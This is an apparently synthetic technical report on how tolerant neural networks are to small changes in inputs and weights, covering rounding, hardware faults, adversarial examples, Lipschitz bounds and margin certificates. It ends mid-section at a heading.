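# Tolerance of neural networks to small changes in inputs and weights

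## Networks, perturbations and what counts as a similar output

A neural network is a mathematical function that contains many adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts those numbers until the function gives useful outputs on a set of examples, such as the right label for a photograph or a plausible next word for a piece of text. After training, the numbers stay fixed, and the network uses them to calculate an output from each input. In practice, neither the input nor the stored numbers are exact. Cameras and microphones add noise, computers round numbers, engineers compress models to fit cheaper hardware, and memory chips occasionally return a wrong bit. The tolerance of a network is the degree to which its output stays the same, or nearly the same, despite such errors.

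*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) traces work on microscopic failures to the 1990s, when researchers hoped to build chips with a physical component for every artificial neuron. Components that small are unreliable, so designers had to know how many could fail before the output degraded.

### A network as a chain of layers

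Most networks do their arithmetic in layers. A layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a grid of numbers (a matrix), adds a second list of numbers, the biases, and applies one simple function to every entry of the result. In symbols, layer *l* computes

z_l = W_l y_(l−1) + b_l, and then y_l = φ(z_l),

where y_0 is the input x, W_l is the matrix, b_l holds the biases and φ is the simple function. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually leaves φ out. The word "weights" will cover everything the network learns in training, biases included, so the whole network is a function f(x; W) of an input and of weights. Because the output of each layer is the input of the next, an error in an early layer passes through all the layers after it.

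A classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, outputs a score, or logit, for each class. A language model outputs a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The network's answer is the class or token with the highest score, although language models in everyday use often draw the next token at random, with probabilities set by the scores.

A network with two inputs and two scores is small enough to work through by hand. Its first layer multiplies the first input by 3 and the second by 1, written as the diagonal matrix diag(3, 1). ReLU follows, then a second layer diag(1, 2), and there are no biases. The first layer turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 1), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the second layer produces the scores (3, 2), so the network chooses the first answer. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest, here 1. As long as both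 inputs are positive, the scores are 3 times the first input and 2 times the second.

### Perturbations

A perturbation is any change in a network's input, weights or intermediate values from their intended values. In the small network, an input of (1.1, 1) instead of (1, 1) gives scores of (3.3, 2). A weight of 3.1 instead of 3 gives (3.1, 2). If the second intermediate value after ReLU is 1.6 instead of 1, the scores become (3, 3.2) and the output changes to the second answer. Engineers write a perturbed input as x + δ and perturbed weights as W + U, where δ and U are the errors.

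A fault is a defect in hardware or software, such as a flipped memory bit, that causes a perturbation. Many perturbations have other causes, such as rounding in normal computer arithmetic or deliberate compression of a model.

A transient fault occurs once and disappears, while a permanent fault stays in the chip. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of language model training on faulty graphics processors, lists the usual causes of permanent faults as manufacturing defects missed in testing, latent defects that become active early in a chip's life, and wear. A permanent defect may have an effect only under certain workloads, temperatures or voltages, and engineers then call the fault intermittent.

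How long a perturbation lasts depends on where the error lands as well as on how long the fault lasts. A computer typically loads the weights into memory once and reuses them for every input, but overwrites intermediate values for each new input. A momentary fault in a stored weight can therefore spoil every output until someone reloads the model. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2021 study of image networks, reflects this difference in its experiments by keeping each of 500 sets of weight faults in place for 1,000 images and drawing a new fault in the intermediate values for every image.

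A norm is a measure of size, used here to say how small a perturbation is. The Euclidean norm, the default from here on, is straight-line length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The max norm is the largest absolute value among the entries. For example, an input change of (−0.1, +0.1) has a Euclidean norm of about 0.14 and a max norm of 0.1.

The effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose each input of the small network may move by 0.1 either way. Lowering the first and raising the second gives scores of (2.7, 2.2) and reduces the margin from 1.0 to 0.5, whereas lowering both gives (2.7, 1.8) and reduces it only to 0.9. If each sign is chosen at random, the chance of getting the worst combination is one in four. With *n* inputs, it falls to one in 2ⁿ.

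An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the network answer wrongly, choosing the worst possible perturbation of that size. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they found barely perceptible changes that made image classifiers err.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a single score that is a weighted sum of *n* inputs, where the weights have average magnitude *m* and each input can move by at most ε. In the worst case, every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so all the contributions add up and the score shifts by εmn. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only about εm√n when the weights are of similar magnitude. The worst-case shift is then about √n times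 the typical random shift, or about 388 times for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which holds 150,528 numbers.

The estimate carries over well to real networks, even though they are not weighted sums. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) reports a gap of the same order, the square root of the input dimension, for a deep network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues moved each pixel value in a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and this changed the label that the image network GoogLeNet gave it.

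Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied "semi-random" noise, a middle case between random and worst-case noise. The perturbation is the worst one within a randomly drawn set of directions, and the more directions the set contains, the closer the result comes to the full worst case. The right model depends on the source of the error. Hardware faults are not deliberate, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that worst-case bounds are too pessimistic for them. But a guarantee that no perturbation of a given size can change the answer has to cover the worst one, however rare it is.

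### Comparing two outputs

The most direct way to measure how much a perturbed network differs from the original is to compute the distance between their lists of scores.

Another way to compare outputs is to convert the scores into probabilities first. The usual conversion, softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the scores (3, 2) become probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Two common measures of the distance between the original probabilities p and the perturbed probabilities q are total variation, which is half the sum of |p − q| over all answers, and KL divergence, which is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all answers. KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

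The coarsest comparison checks only whether the two networks choose the same answer. An answer change occurs when the perturbed network gives a different answer from the original on the same input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists many names for the share of inputs with an answer change, including disagreement, churn and jitter. Papers also define "flip" differently. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) counts any change of the top token, while *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counts only changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This report calls the second kind a correctness flip. A switch from one wrong answer to another is an answer change but not a correctness flip.

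The measures do not move in step, as the small network shows when its input drifts away from (1, 1):

| Input | Scores | Distance between scores | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | first |
| (0.95, 1.05) | (2.85, 2.10) | 0.18 | 0.052 | 0.006 | first |
| (0.90, 1.10) | (2.70, 2.20) | 0.36 | 0.109 | 0.026 | first |
| (0.79, 1.21) | (2.37, 2.42) | 0.76 | 0.244 | 0.123 | second |

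The perturbation doubles from the second row to the third. The distance between scores also doubles, and total variation very nearly doubles, but the KL divergence quadruples. Felicio explains that, in general, a small shift ε in the scores changes the margin in proportion to ε, whereas the KL divergence can grow only as ε² because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed.

Across 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models, Felicio found that the share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. Converting KL divergence into a share of changed tokens requires its square root and a factor that varied fourfold between models and texts. The close match with total variation holds for averages over many tokens, and it weakened on computer code for two models that Felicio tested later. On a single input, total variation gives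 little indication of whether the answer changes; in the third row of the table, it is 0.109 and the answer is unchanged.

### Smooth scores, sudden answers

Multiplication, addition and ReLU are continuous, so a network built from them is continuous too. The change in its scores will stay below any chosen limit if the change in the input or the weights is small enough. How small it must be depends on how steeply the scores can change. The Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on that steepness.

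The chosen answer cannot change gradually, because there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with bounded sensitivity, therefore separates the continuous score function from the classifier that picks the highest score. The classifier's answer changes abruptly at the decision boundary, where the top two scores tie. In the small network, both scores are 2.4 at the input (0.8, 1.2). Moving the input across this point, from (0.81, 1.19) to (0.79, 1.21), changes the scores from (2.43, 2.38) to (2.37, 2.42). Neither score moves by more than 0.06, yet the answer changes. The margin measures how far the scores are from such a tie, which makes it the most useful single number to know about an output.

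Szegedy and colleagues were speaking loosely when they described the mappings that networks learn as "fairly discontinuous". The scores of the networks they studied are continuous, though they may be very steep.

Sparse mixture-of-experts networks, which are widely used, break the rule. A layer in such a network contains many sub-networks ("experts"), and a small scoring function selects only the *k* highest-scoring ones for each input. Where the experts ranked *k* and *k* + 1 tie, an arbitrarily small change can swap one for the other and make the layer's output jump. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that the inputs producing exact ties have zero volume in the input space. The regions close to ties do have volume, most of it around ties between just two experts. In these networks, a comfortable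 margin between the final scores is not enough by itself to ensure a stable result, because those scores can also change abruptly.

### How a computer stores the numbers

Every weight and every score sits in memory as a fixed number of bits, so most values are slightly off from the start. The usual scheme, floating point, resembles scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits called the exponent sets the scale as a power of two, and a second group, the mantissa, holds the digits. The format bf16 ("brain floating point", after the Google team that devised it) has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits, and *ZipCCL* (2026), a paper on compressing the data that processors exchange, names it as the format most common in the training of language models. Its ordinary values have the form

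± 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.mantissa,

where the mantissa bits are the binary digits after the point.

The weight 3 in the small network is 2 × 1.5, which bf16 stores exactly. It cannot store 3.1 exactly. Seven mantissa bits allow 128 steps between one power of two and the next, so the available values between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart, and the nearest to 3.1 is 3.09375. Rounding to the nearest value changes a number by at most one part in 256, about 0.4 percent. Older 16-bit numbers use 5 bits for the exponent and 10 for the mantissa, which gives finer steps over a much narrower range. According to *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019), bf16 is attractive because it covers the same range as the standard 32-bit format, so training runs with unchanged settings.

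The gaps between neighbouring bf16 values widen as the numbers get larger, so large scores are rounded more coarsely. Between 16 and 32 the gap is 0.125, and two scores that differ by less than that can round to the same value. Felicio found exact ties between the top two tokens at 0.15 to 6.21 percent of steps, depending on the model and the text, with a median of 1.16 percent. The bit layout also explains why one flipped bit can be harmless and another disastrous. Flipping a mantissa bit changes a number by at most half its value, while flipping an exponent bit can multiply it by an enormous factor.

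### Tolerance, accuracy and new kinds of data

Accuracy is how well a network's answers match the truth, while tolerance is how well they match the answers the same network would have given without the perturbation. A network whose last layer consists of zeros is useless, but it tolerates any input noise because it gives the same output for every input. Brau and colleagues note that any guarantee that an answer is stable does not prove the answer correct, since a network that is confidently wrong at one input may remain wrong throughout the neighbourhood of that input.

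Fault tolerance is the narrower notion that concerns hardware and software defects. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a network (ε, δ)-fault tolerant if the probability that faults raise its loss (the penalty for wrong outputs) by ε or more is at most δ. The increase is measured from the network's own fault-free loss, so an inaccurate network can still be fault tolerant. Some researchers do consider accuracy and tolerance together. For networks that output a quantity rather than a choice, Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on the average squared error for a given amount of input noise. The relevant limit for such networks is the output tolerance, the largest output change that the use in question can accept, because they have no margin.

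A network that tolerates small perturbations may still perform poorly on new kinds of data. A photograph of a street under snow or from an unfamiliar angle differs from the training photographs in nearly every pixel, often by a lot, though a person would recognize the same street. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that such realistic variation does not fit the model x + δ with a small bound on δ. A driver-assistance network could therefore withstand every pixel change of up to 0.007 and still fail in snow.

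## Why small changes should usually leave the output nearly the same, and when they should not

If a network's output changes sharply after a tiny perturbation, the network is usually a poor model of whatever it predicts. Four premises support this view:

1. Inputs and stored weights always carry some error.
2. The true value of the predicted quantity usually varies little within the range of that error.
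3. A model whose output varies much more than the true value must be wrong somewhere nearby.
4. Tests cover a finite number of inputs, and their results extend to the inputs in between only if something limits how fast the output can vary.

The conclusion holds usually rather than always, because some small changes do alter the right answer.

### From small errors to wrong outputs

It is safe to assume that physical measurements and stored weights contain some error, because of sensor noise and rounding. This assumption is less safe for inputs recorded exactly, such as typed text.

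Whether the true value varies little is an empirical question, and researchers have tested it for images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) used four collections of labelled images and measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. They used the max norm on pixel values between 0 and 1, and compared the smallest distance with the size of the perturbations that researchers typically use in experiments.

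| Collection | Typical perturbation | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The distance between classes is at least three times the size of the typical perturbation, and 36 times in Restricted ImageNet. Yang and colleagues had to exclude a few images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet because some were duplicates with conflicting labels and others were extremely noisy.

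The step from excessive variation to error is a short proof. Write g(x) for the true value at input x and f(x) for the model's output. Suppose the true values at two inputs x and x′ differ by at most η, while the outputs differ by more than η + 2τ. By the triangle inequality,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ |f(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − g(x′)| + |g(x′) − f(x′)|.

The left side exceeds η + 2τ and the middle term on the right is at most η, so the model's two errors add up to more than 2τ, and at least one exceeds τ.

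For example, suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead from each of two consecutive video frames. The real distance can change by at most η = 0.2 metres between frames. If the estimates are 20 and 24 metres, at least one is wrong by 1.9 metres or more. An engineer can work this out without knowing the real distance, but can't tell which estimate is off by that much. For a classifier, η is zero whenever two inputs have the same true label, so if the network gives them different labels, at least one is wrong.

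Changes to the weights are a simpler case, because the true value does not depend on the weights and η is therefore always zero. If rounding the weights moves the output on some input by more than 2τ, then the original network, the rounded one, or both are wrong on that input by more than τ. This holds for every input as long as the task has a single right answer, but a language model asked to write a letter could produce two different drafts that are both acceptable.

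### What tests can establish

Suppose a test shows that a model's error at one input is e. If the model and the true quantity have Lipschitz constants L and M, which limit how steeply each can change, then the error at an input a distance h away is at most e + (L + M)h. Without knowing L, an engineer can use the test to bound the error only at the tested input.

Even with L, covering the whole input space soon becomes impossible. For a network with five inputs, each between 0 and 1, placing one test in every cell of side 0.1 takes 10⁵, or 100,000, tests, because there are ten cells along each input. Each further input multiplies that number by ten. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and dividing each pixel's range in half produces 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, about 10²³⁶. Cells of a given side also become less useful as inputs are added, because each test has to cover points farther away. The distance from the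 centre of a cell of side 0.1 to its corner is 0.11 with five inputs but 1.4 with 784.

Random testing takes far less computation, but it estimates how often errors occur without locating them. A network with no errors on 10 million randomly drawn inputs very probably has an error rate below about three in ten million, however many pixels each input has. Any remaining errors may still be easy to find by searching for them. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an online essay on adversarial examples, describes an experiment in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point in a high-dimensional space lay on. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million random samples. Its decision boundary was an ellipsoid that should have fitted between the spheres, but along most of its axes it lay inside the inner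 sphere or outside the outer one. The network therefore misclassified some points on the spheres that the random samples had missed.

Tests with known kinds of perturbation have the same limit. Brau and colleagues point out that these tests give no information about perturbations outside the tested set, and that many published defences seemed to work until other researchers searched for failures more effectively.

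### Small changes that should change the answer

Losing a single decimal point turns a prescription for 2.5 mg into one for 25 mg, a tenfold increase in the dose. A network that checks prescriptions must respond to this change, because if it treated the two texts alike, it would also accept a real tenfold overdose. If a scanner dropped the point by mistake, the network's tolerance to small changes cannot recover it, because the information is no longer in the input. The network needs another source, such as the patient's weight or the usual range for the drug.

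Removing the word "not" from "do not give penicillin" reverses the instruction. Typed text normally reaches the network exactly as written, so there is little measurement error to tolerate and good reason for the output to depend on every word. Brau and colleagues describe guarantees for text classifiers that cover any change of up to a stated number of token edits. If "not" is one token, a guarantee for a single edit around this sentence would also cover the sentence without it. A classifier that decides whether the patient may have penicillin would then provably give the same answer for both sentences, and would be wrong for one of them. Categories in tables of data raise the same problem. When Levene and Harris measured tolerance to noise, they perturbed only the numeric entries, because changing an entry such as a patient's gender would alter the meaning of the record.

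In chess, a king and pawn can often beat a lone king, but without the pawn the game is a draw. A chess program is given the exact position, so it doesn't need to tolerate a missing pawn. But it must tolerate rounding in its weights, because the way they are stored doesn't affect the value of the position.

An obstacle that fills only a few pixels is a harder case, because camera noise can change an image as much as removing the obstacle does. Suppose a distant pedestrian occupies 5 by 5 pixels of a 224 by 224 colour photograph, with three colour values per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. If changing each of those 75 values by 0.5 removes the pedestrian, the Euclidean norm of the change is about 4.3. Noise with the same norm, spread evenly over the whole photograph, changes each value by only 0.011, or about three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A driver-assistance network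 should ignore this noise but change its output when the pedestrian is removed, although the two perturbations have the same norm.

### "Small" depends on the distance

Removing the pedestrian changes the image by 0.5 in the max norm and the faint noise changes it by 0.011, so this norm easily separates these two cases, but it fails on others. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites a pattern with a max norm of 16/255 that makes a photograph of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, while random noise of that size has no meaning. Tramèr and colleagues also replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with a Euclidean norm of 19, and showed that random noise of the same norm leaves the goldfinch plainly visible.

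People can be sensitive to particular small changes too. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reports that Gaziv and colleagues altered photographs by a Euclidean norm of 30, while two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. They chose the changes to mislead networks they had trained to withstand perturbations, and the changes also affected what human viewers reported seeing. Random changes of the same size had no effect on the viewers.

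An ideal distance would place every input with the same label as a given input x closer to x than any input with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues call such a distance aligned with human labels, and prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. Anyone who had an aligned distance could solve the task by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving every new input the label of the nearest example.

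Any simpler distance exposes the network to one of two errors. For an input x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters its true label. If the distance is not aligned at x, some change larger than ε* leaves the true label the same. A network that tolerates changes only up to ε* may answer wrongly after that change, while one that tolerates all changes up to some larger size must give the same answer even after a change that alters the true label.

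### Excessive invariance

The same triangle inequality argument works with the model's outputs and the true values swapped. If the true values at two inputs differ by more than η + 2τ but the outputs differ by at most η, the model is wrong by more than τ for at least one of the inputs. Researchers call this failure excessive invariance.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that an image network can ignore changes that should alter its output. They used a network that can run backwards, from output to image. Its last layer contains 1,000 scores, one for each class, and many other numbers that have no effect on the answer. They combined the scores from one photograph with the other numbers from a second and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it the same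 1,000 probabilities as the first. A search for such pictures on ResNet-152, a conventional image network that cannot run backwards, produced nearly the same effect. They attribute the failure partly to cross-entropy, the usual training penalty, which rewards the right label but not the use of all the evidence for it.

Those changes to the image were large. Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes that would alter the label people give an image. They used MNIST digits because networks can withstand unusually large perturbations on them. Forty people labeled the altered test digits, and a label counted as changed if at least 70 percent agreed on a new one. Altering about 25 of the 784 pixels changed the labels of 55 out of 100 digits. When an algorithm could change every pixel's value by up to 0.4, it changed the labels of 37 out of 100, and edits made by hand within the same limit changed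 the labels of 88 percent of 50 digits.

They then gave these digits to a network with certificates. A certificate is a computed radius around an input within which the network's answer provably cannot change. The network had a certified accuracy of 87 percent at radius 0.4, meaning that it answered 87 percent of test digits correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. On the 100 digits that the algorithm had altered by up to 0.4, it gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63 percent of the time. On the digits edited by hand, it agreed with the human labels 12 percent of the time. The proof behind the certificates was correct, but it was a mistake to assume that every digit within 0.4 of a "3" is still a "3".

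Training networks to tolerate perturbations made them more likely to miss changes that matter. Tramèr and colleagues tested networks on digits that people labeled differently after a few pixels were changed. An ordinary network agreed with people on 80 percent of these digits, while networks designed to withstand perturbations agreed on 27 to 58 percent. Agreement fell further as the networks were trained against larger perturbations. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had reported an effect in the same direction. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training data helped, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary one. The altered digits are rare by design, so these percentages measure a weakness rather than everyday accuracy.

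### Whether tolerance must cost accuracy

Networks trained to withstand perturbations often classify unperturbed inputs less accurately, as *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes. Researchers disagree about whether this drop in accuracy is inevitable or only a result of current training methods.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which any classifier that is more than 95 percent accurate must be vulnerable to small changes in its inputs. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong input matches the label 95 percent of the time. Many weak inputs each follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred a tiny distance μ from zero on the label's side. With 10,000 weak inputs and μ = 0.03, the sign of each one matches the label only 51 percent of the time, but the sign of their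 average matches it 99.9 percent of the time. A classifier therefore has to use the weak inputs to exceed 95 percent accuracy. An attacker who shifts each of them by 2μ, or 0.06, toward the opposite label gives them exactly the distribution they would have for that label.

The attack limits the accuracy of every classifier on this task. Suppose a classifier is 99 percent accurate without an attack. The strong input is wrong in 5 percent of cases, so even if all of the classifier's mistakes fall there, it errs on at most a fifth of those cases. In the other 95 percent, the strong input is right, and the attack makes each case look just like one of the opposite label in which the strong input is wrong. The classifier gives the opposite label in at least four fifths of these attacked cases, so its accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95 percent, or 19 percent. Counting the cases in which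 the strong input is wrong does not raise this limit. In general, if the strong input is right with probability q and the classifier errs on a share s of unperturbed inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most s·q/(1 − q). A classifier that uses only the strong input is 95 percent accurate with or without the attack.

The theorem holds even with unlimited training data, but it requires that the strong input is sometimes wrong and that the perturbation is at least 2μ, the distance between the centres of the two classes on each weak input.

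Yang and colleagues reply that real images do not meet these conditions. Bell curves have no outer limit, so the classes in the constructed task overlap, whereas the image classes they measured lie well apart. They prove that if every two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is always right and tolerates any perturbation smaller than r. It scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of that class, divided by r, and chooses the class with the lowest score. For an unperturbed input, the right class scores 0 and all others score at least 2. A perturbation smaller than r changes each score by less than 1, so the right class stays below 1 and the others stay above 1.

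The proof assumes that the classifier's designer knows every possible member of every class, but the measurements cover only collected images. Among these images, half the smallest distance between MNIST classes is 0.37, yet Tramèr and colleagues changed the human label of 21 out of 100 digits by moving pixels by no more than 0.3. Recognizable digits evidently exist in the gaps between the collected ones. The evidence for separation is better at the typical perturbation of 0.1.

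Training may also fail to find a good classifier even when one exists. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues tried adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst perturbation found for each example. Accuracy under attack reached about 93 percent on the training images but only 44 percent on new ones. This gap supports their view that the difficulty lies largely in learning from limited data, since overlapping classes would have prevented such a close fit to the training images.

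A limit on steepness does not by itself rule out the classifier in their proof. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 theorem by Murari and colleagues, which shows that ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, whose layers add their result to their input, can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 as closely as desired. A single output is enough to separate two classes. Whether the theorem extends to several outputs is unknown.

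### How many weights a smooth fit needs

A good classifier may exist and still require a very large network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a model with P weights that fits n training examples, each with d inputs. They proved that if the model fits noisy labels more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

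√(nd/P),

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how far below the noise level the fit goes. Fitting n examples at all takes roughly n weights. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded takes about nd, which is d times as many. For MNIST, with 60,000 digits of 784 pixels, nd is about 47 million. The formula gives 10 for a network with a hundredth as many weights.

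The proof assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, including bell curves and the uniform distribution on a sphere. Under isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant has nearly the same value at almost every input. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L therefore has a probability of only about e^(−nd/L²) of fitting n random labels of +1 and −1. A model with P weights of limited size can represent roughly e^P distinguishable functions. If nd/L² is much larger than P, probably none of them fits the labels, so L must be at least about √(nd/P). Keeping L constant therefore requires about nd weights. This requirement is close to the best possible, because Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth fit with n(d + 1) weights.

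The theorem concerns how closely a model fits its training data, not how accurate it is on new data. If the labels contained no noise, a small smooth model might fit them perfectly. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the fit reaches the noise level could also avoid the need for a large model. They estimate that good tolerance on ImageNet would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ weights, while the networks trained on it at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They call this estimate "highly speculative", and it rests on a guess that the photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than their number of pixels suggests.

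The need for so many weights also depends on the assumption of isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and derives a weaker requirement, which a number of weights proportional to n may be enough to meet. Bubeck and Sellke left open how the training fit and the Lipschitz constant together determine accuracy on new, perturbed data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) studies this connection.

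Other recent work has narrowed down when tolerance conflicts with accuracy. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studies data with a misleading correlation, such as cows that nearly always appear on grass. Training with perturbations can make a network either more or less dependable when the correlation no longer holds, depending largely on how well the genuine features separate the classes. The experiments use mainly synthetic data.

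*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) questions the trade-off. It cites Nakkiran's proposal that accuracy falls because the models are too simple for the harder task, which agrees with Bubeck and Sellke's emphasis on model size. It also builds on a proof that adversarial training approaches a classifier with the lowest possible error rate as the training perturbation shrinks towards zero, and adds guarantees for finite data under certain assumptions. These results are consistent with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which applies only to perturbations of at least 2μ.

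## Lipschitz constants and margins: how far an output can move when the input moves

If an engineer knows how steeply a network's scores can change and how large its margin is at some input, they can easily calculate a radius around that input within which the network's answer cannot change. It is harder to find a bound on the steepness that is both reliable and small enough to be useful.

### From continuity to the Lipschitz condition

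A function f is continuous at an input x if for every distance t > 0 there is a radius r > 0 such that all inputs within r of x have outputs within t of f(x). Because r can be arbitrarily small, a network could be continuous and still need an input accurate to a billionth to keep its scores accurate to a tenth.

The Lipschitz condition adds the missing rate. It requires that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

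for all inputs x and x′, where the double bars stand for the norm. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds. If L is 3, an input error of size 0.01 moves the scores by at most 0.03.

Some continuous functions have no Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) gives √|x| and eˣ as examples. Between x = 0 and x = 0.0001, √|x| rises by 0.01, which is 100 times the change in x, and this ratio grows without limit as the interval shrinks toward zero. The slope of eˣ is finite at every point but grows without limit as x increases.

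Usama and Chang (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks with Lipschitz Continuity*, call a function locally Lipschitz if every point has a ball around it on which some constant bounds the ratio of output change to input change, and globally Lipschitz if a single constant bounds that ratio over the whole domain. The exponential function is locally but not globally Lipschitz, and the square root is not even locally Lipschitz at zero.

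A network's Jacobian at an input x is the matrix of rates at which each score changes with each input number. The local Lipschitz constant at x is the spectral norm of this matrix, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The global constant is the smallest number that no local constant exceeds. If we divide the straight line between two inputs into tiny steps, each step changes the output by at most this number times the step's length, so the total change is at most this number times the distance between the inputs. The slope of ReLU is undefined at zero, but the points where this happens are too sparse to affect the result.

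The two-layer network from the start of the report multiplies its inputs by diag(3, 1), applies ReLU and multiplies by diag(1, 2). When both inputs are positive, its Jacobian is diag(3, 2) and its local constant is 3. When only the second input is positive, ReLU sets the first to zero, so the Jacobian is diag(0, 2) and the local constant is 2. When both are negative, the scores stay at (0, 0) and the local constant is 0. The global constant is the largest local constant, 3.

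### Multiplying the layers' constants

Nobody can read the Jacobian of a large network at every possible input, but a bound on the global constant follows from the layers one at a time. Suppose a layer g has constant L₁ and the next layer h has constant L₂. Then

‖h(g(x)) − h(g(x′))‖ ≤ L₂ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L₂L₁ ‖x − x′‖.

Repeating the step for every layer shows that the constant of a chain is at most the product of the layers' constants.

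A linear layer computes Wx + b. Subtracting its outputs for two inputs x and x′ cancels the bias and leaves W(x − x′), so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. For a network of linear layers and ReLUs, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is the product of the layers' spectral norms. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) write in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that Szegedy and colleagues first described this bound, in the paper that introduced adversarial examples.

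A bound that multiplies the spectral norms of many layers grows or shrinks quickly with depth. Fifty layers with a norm of 1.2 each give a bound of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, which would allow an input error of 0.001 to move the scores by up to 9.1. With norms of 0.9, the bound is 0.005, and the scores hardly respond to the input. Only norms very close to 1 keep a deep network's bound moderate. The same is true of residual layers, which add their result to their input. If the added part has a Lipschitz constant of 0.2, the whole layer has a constant of at most 1.2, because the input passes through with a factor of 1.

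### The margin certificate

Let m be the margin at an input x. Suppose a perturbation δ changes the highest score by a and another score by b. The other score started at least m lower, so it can catch up only if b − a is at least m.

For any two numbers, (b − a)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), since the right side exceeds the left by (a + b)². The sum a² + b² is no larger than the squared norm of the change in all the scores, which the Lipschitz condition limits to (L‖δ‖)². Taking square roots gives

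b − a ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

No other answer can catch up as long as the right side is below m, and so the answer cannot change for any perturbation with

‖δ‖ < m / (√2 · L).

The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the change in output lowers the highest score and raises its rival by the same amount. Brau and colleagues stress that the certificate takes little compute once L is known, because a single run of the network gives the margin and one division gives the radius.

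*Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (Abduweili and Liu, 2024) gives the radius for the max norm as m/(2L), where L is the Lipschitz constant with both inputs and scores measured in that norm. Each score can move by up to L‖δ‖, so the gap between two scores can shrink by up to 2L‖δ‖. For a matrix, L is the largest sum of absolute values along any row.

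A network that outputs a quantity has no margin, so the application determines how much the output may change. If the application can tolerate a change of τ, the input can be off by up to τ/L, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant.

### Why the certificate stops short of the boundary

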